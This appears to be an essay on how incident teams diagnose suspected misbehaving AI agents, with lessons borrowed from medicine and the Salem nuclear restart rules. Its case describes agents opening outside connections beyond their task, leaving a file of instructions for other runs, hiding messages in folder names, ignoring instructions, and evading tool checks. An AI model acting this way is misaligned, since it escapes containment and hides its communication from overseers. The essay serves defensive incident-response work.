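Suppose the team sees the same two clues but undervalues them. The starting odds are 5.5 to 1 in favour of misconfiguration over the agent. Recurring alerts are three times as probable if the agent is the cause (0.6 / 0.2), and the match with tool calls is nine times as probable (0.9 / 0.1). Multiplied together, the clues favour the agent by 27 to 1. Dividing 27 by 5.5 gives the correct odds, 4.9 to 1 in favour of the agent.

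A team attached to its first idea might replace each likelihood ratio against misconfiguration with its square root. It would treat 3 as about 1.7 and 9 as 3, so the clues together would favor the agent by only 5.2 to 1. Dividing by 5.5 gives 0.94, or nearly even odds. If the team treats the other two explanations the same way, it ends with misconfiguration at 41% and the agent at 39%, so it sees no reason to change its diagnosis.

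The square root is only a convenient way to represent the bias, and nobody has measured the bias's size in incident responders. But its direction matches Nurek and colleagues' finding that family doctors mostly underrated evidence for the diagnosis they did not favour. Nobody on this team is being obviously unreasonable, because calling a strong clue "fairly suggestive" is an easy mistake to defend. To reach the correct odds of 4.9 to 1, the team would need further evidence worth 27 to 1.

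The team should write down in advance what would overturn its diagnosis. At 4:00, before anyone has compared the times, the incident lead writes, "If the alerts match tool calls in several runs, we treat the agents as the leading explanation." When the team finds a match at 5:30, the note makes it harder to dismiss as a coincidence. The team can still depart from the note, for instance if someone realizes that a faulty tool-call route could explain the match, but it has to record the reason and a test for it.

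### Signs of lock-in and vagabonding

An incident lead can watch for both errors. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, describe the habits of fixated and vagabonding trainee anaesthetists, which suggest what to look for in an incident team:

| | Lock-in | Vagabonding |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and fixes | The team resets the same firewall rule for the third time | It drops tests before the results arrive |
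| Odd findings | Each gets its own excuse | Each becomes a new theory |
| Leading explanation | It stays the same after surprising results | It changes when there are no new results |
| "What would change your mind?" | Nobody can answer | Almost anything would |

None of these signs proves a team is wrong. A team with the right diagnosis also keeps it for hours, and some firewall rules need three attempts. The list of unexplained observations makes the first error easier to spot, because a locked-in team's list tends to grow while its diagnosis stays the same. At 5:00 the list for this case has one entry, an unfamiliar file in the runs' shared storage.

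Fixed review times are supposed to catch lock-in, but reviewing too often could encourage vagabonding. In one set of simulations by Morrison and colleagues, the simulated doctors began to vagabond once each diagnostic step took more than about seven minutes. That figure applies only to the model, but it suggests timing reviews by how fast test results come back. If a search of the training records takes 45 minutes, reviews every 15 minutes will mostly produce new opinions, because the team will hold most of them before the results arrive. This team reviews its diagnosis once an hour. It can tighten containment at any time, but it changes the diagnosis between reviews only if the evidence it named in advance turns up.

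To prevent vagabonding, Morrison and colleagues suggest generating alternatives more slowly, acting with more confidence and keeping the leading diagnosis long enough to test it. This advice is risky for a team that is already fixated on one diagnosis, so the lead needs to work out which problem the team has.

### Handing over at seven

At 7:00 the day shift arrives. A note that reads "agent escaped, contained" would turn a 74% probability into a fact. The night team writes this instead:

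- **Observed:** 14 alerts in four runs since 3:40, all to the same outside address. All 14 coincide with tool calls. We blocked outgoing traffic at 3:52, and the firewall has stopped every attempt since then.
- **Inferred:** Agents acting outside their task, about 74%. The main alternative is a fault in the tool-call route.
- **Unexplained:** A file in the shared storage that nobody recognises.
- **Not done:** Nobody has run the scripted tool calls or opened the file.

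A day engineer who disagrees with the 74% estimate can start again from the first item. Microsoft similarly advises responders to state what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about each. It also recommends structured handovers, though mainly to relieve tired staff.

The best evidence for structured handovers comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) found that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals introduced a standard handover with training for junior doctors. The study compared periods before and after the change and did not test whether separating observations from inferences had an effect by itself.

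The ticket's category needs the same care as the note. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue" because it involved a compromised platform. That was a reasonable inference from an accurate observation. If the category field allows only one choice, the day team should be able to enter "cause not established".

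### What must the team explain before restarting?

On 22 February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey failed to open when they should have shut the reactor down automatically. An operator shut it down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure. Three days later, as the reactor was starting up, the breakers failed again, and this time about 30 seconds passed before an operator shut it down. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), plant staff discovered the first failure on 26 February, when questions from the commission led them to re-examine a computer printout.

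Staff had already tried to fix the breakers in January. After one failed at the neighbouring reactor, they cleaned and lubricated the part they suspected, in that breaker and in all the breakers at this reactor. The breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later. After the second failure, staff lubricated all but one of the failed parts. This made the cause harder to find, because they could no longer reproduce the fault and the remaining part was later damaged.

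The NRC responded in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) by demanding that every nuclear plant operator have programmes to ensure that the causes of unplanned shutdowns are "fully understood prior to plant restart". The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* lists the conditions the NRC looked for. The review team must establish the root cause and the sequence of events, correct the cause, check that the main safety systems responded within their limits, and find no new safety concern. If it cannot meet one of these conditions, an independent group assesses the event. The team leader and an engineer, such as the shift technical adviser, must both agree to the restart. If either refuses, the reactor stays off until the independent group has reviewed the event. The plant must also preserve the physical evidence.

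Most of this would work for AI training. By Wednesday the scripted tool calls have set off no alerts, and the training records show that the agents opened the connections themselves. The company closes the route they used and wants to resume, but the engineer who has to agree refuses because nobody has explained the file in the shared storage. Somebody opens it and finds instructions for reaching the outside address, which an agent left during a run on Sunday. Closing the route would not have removed the file or stopped agents from leaving others.

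OpenAI's leaders had no list of things to explain when testing resumed on 7 July. Rebuilding the package server had removed the agents' messages, but OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the first message board existed. After the restart, the agents made a new board by writing messages in folder names instead of files. If somebody had listed the odd files, the leaders might have asked what the agents had been using them for.

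Taken strictly, though, "fully understood" would be too demanding a standard. Microsoft points out that harmful behaviour in an AI system can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments and user actions, and that responders should not wait for certainty. The NRC did not require certainty at Salem either. Its investigators found several contributing causes, such as dirt, wear and poor lubrication, and it was prepared to accept a restart with new parts and extra tests while longer studies continued. A workable rule for AI would be for the team to explain each item on the list or have an independent reviewer confirm that the item could not defeat the containment.

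The fix also has to be strong enough to stop the behaviour. In a reconstruction of the first step of the Hugging Face incident, Wang and colleagues told agents not to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents that lacked a key for their task posted requests anyway. Checks outside the model tended to do better. In another reconstruction, a software tool changed after somebody had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the system checked a fingerprint of the tool's description at every call. But some checks were easy to get round, and some of the harm returned when Wang and colleagues altered an attack to evade a particular check on the agent's tools.

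Microsoft recommends a watch period after each fix, because an AI system can behave well in one test and badly in the next. If one run in ten misbehaved before the fix, five runs in a row would be clean 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5) even if the fix did nothing. The watch period would have to include 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. This assumes that the runs are independent, which they wouldn't be if they shared a message board.

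### A drill that could measure lock-in

A drill could show whether any of this helps. The organisers would write two versions of a realistic set of alerts and logs, one in which agents caused the traffic and one in which a wrong setting did. If they used only the first version, a team that always blamed the agents would get a perfect score. They would randomly assign each team a version and a first cue, which is either true or false. For example, a team facing misbehaving agents might receive a ticket marked "possible agent activity" or one marked "suspected misconfiguration". After that, teams with the same version would get the same evidence at the same times.

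Every ten minutes, each team records its leading explanation and a probability for it. Before the drill, assessors who have seen neither the cue nor the answer read the evidence in order and mark the point at which it favours the true cause. The organisers can then score two things:

- **Time to revise.** For teams with a false cue, this is the number of minutes between the assessors' mark and the team's switch to the true cause. Teams that never switch stay in the results, because leaving them out would hide the worst cases of lock-in.
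- **Wrong revisions.** For teams with a true cue, this is how often they abandon the right explanation.

By the end, teams with the same version have seen the same evidence apart from the first cue, so any difference in their final probabilities beyond chance must come from that cue. The organisers can also test one of the borrowed steps by randomly assigning half of the teams to name in advance the evidence that would overturn their diagnosis.

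Doctors have run similar drills. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* reports that 63% of participants made fixation errors, and that those who gathered more information during a simulated allergic reaction diagnosed it correctly more often. But an error rate alone can't show how much of the problem came from a misleading first cue. Rudolph worked with anaesthetists at Harvard Medical School to develop and test a technique for reducing fixation, then revised her theory and some of her measures. The organisers of an AI drill should choose their measures beforehand, so that they can't later pick the ones that make the training look good.

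The main obstacle is finding enough teams. Suppose 60% of teams given a false cue are wrong at the end, compared with 30% of those given a true cue. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the organisers would need about 42 teams in each group. Few companies have that many, so several companies would have to share one scenario and keep it secret. Participants would also know that it was a drill and might distrust the first ticket more than usual, which would make lock-in look rarer than it is. Telling staff that some tickets will contain mistakes, and then adding the cue to routine exercises, would reduce this problem.

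A company has to report the two scores together. If training cut the median time to revise a diagnosis from 50 minutes to 30 but raised wrong revisions from 10% to 35%, it would have replaced some of the lock-in with vagabonding, yet a company that measured only the time to revise would conclude that the training had worked.
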